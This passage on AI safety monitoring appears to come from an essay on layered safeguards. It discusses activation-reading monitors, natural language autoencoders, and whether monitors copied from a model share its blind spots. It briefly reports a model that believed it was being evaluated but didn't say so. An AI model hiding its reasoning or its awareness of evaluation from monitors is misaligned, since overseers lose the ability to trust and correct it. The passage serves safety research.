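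Anthropic wants these monitors for similar reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at the company that models' written reasoning and outputs will become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read activations could catch some of what the text leaves out, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them.

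*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

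Both models in the tool start as copies of the model they are meant to explain. This probably helps them interpret its activations, but if the original model has learned to treat a certain kind of harmful request as harmless, the copies monitoring it begin with the same mistake. Training then changes the copies, and reconstructing an activation is a very different task from answering a request, so they won't necessarily fail on the same inputs as the original. Developers would need to measure how often they do, as Knight and Leveson did for their 27 programs.

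There is still little evidence on whether a model's safeguards fail separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood efficacy and limits. For layered safeguards, one of the most useful figures a developer could publish is how often each layer catches cases the others missed, including cases from attackers who knew about every layer.
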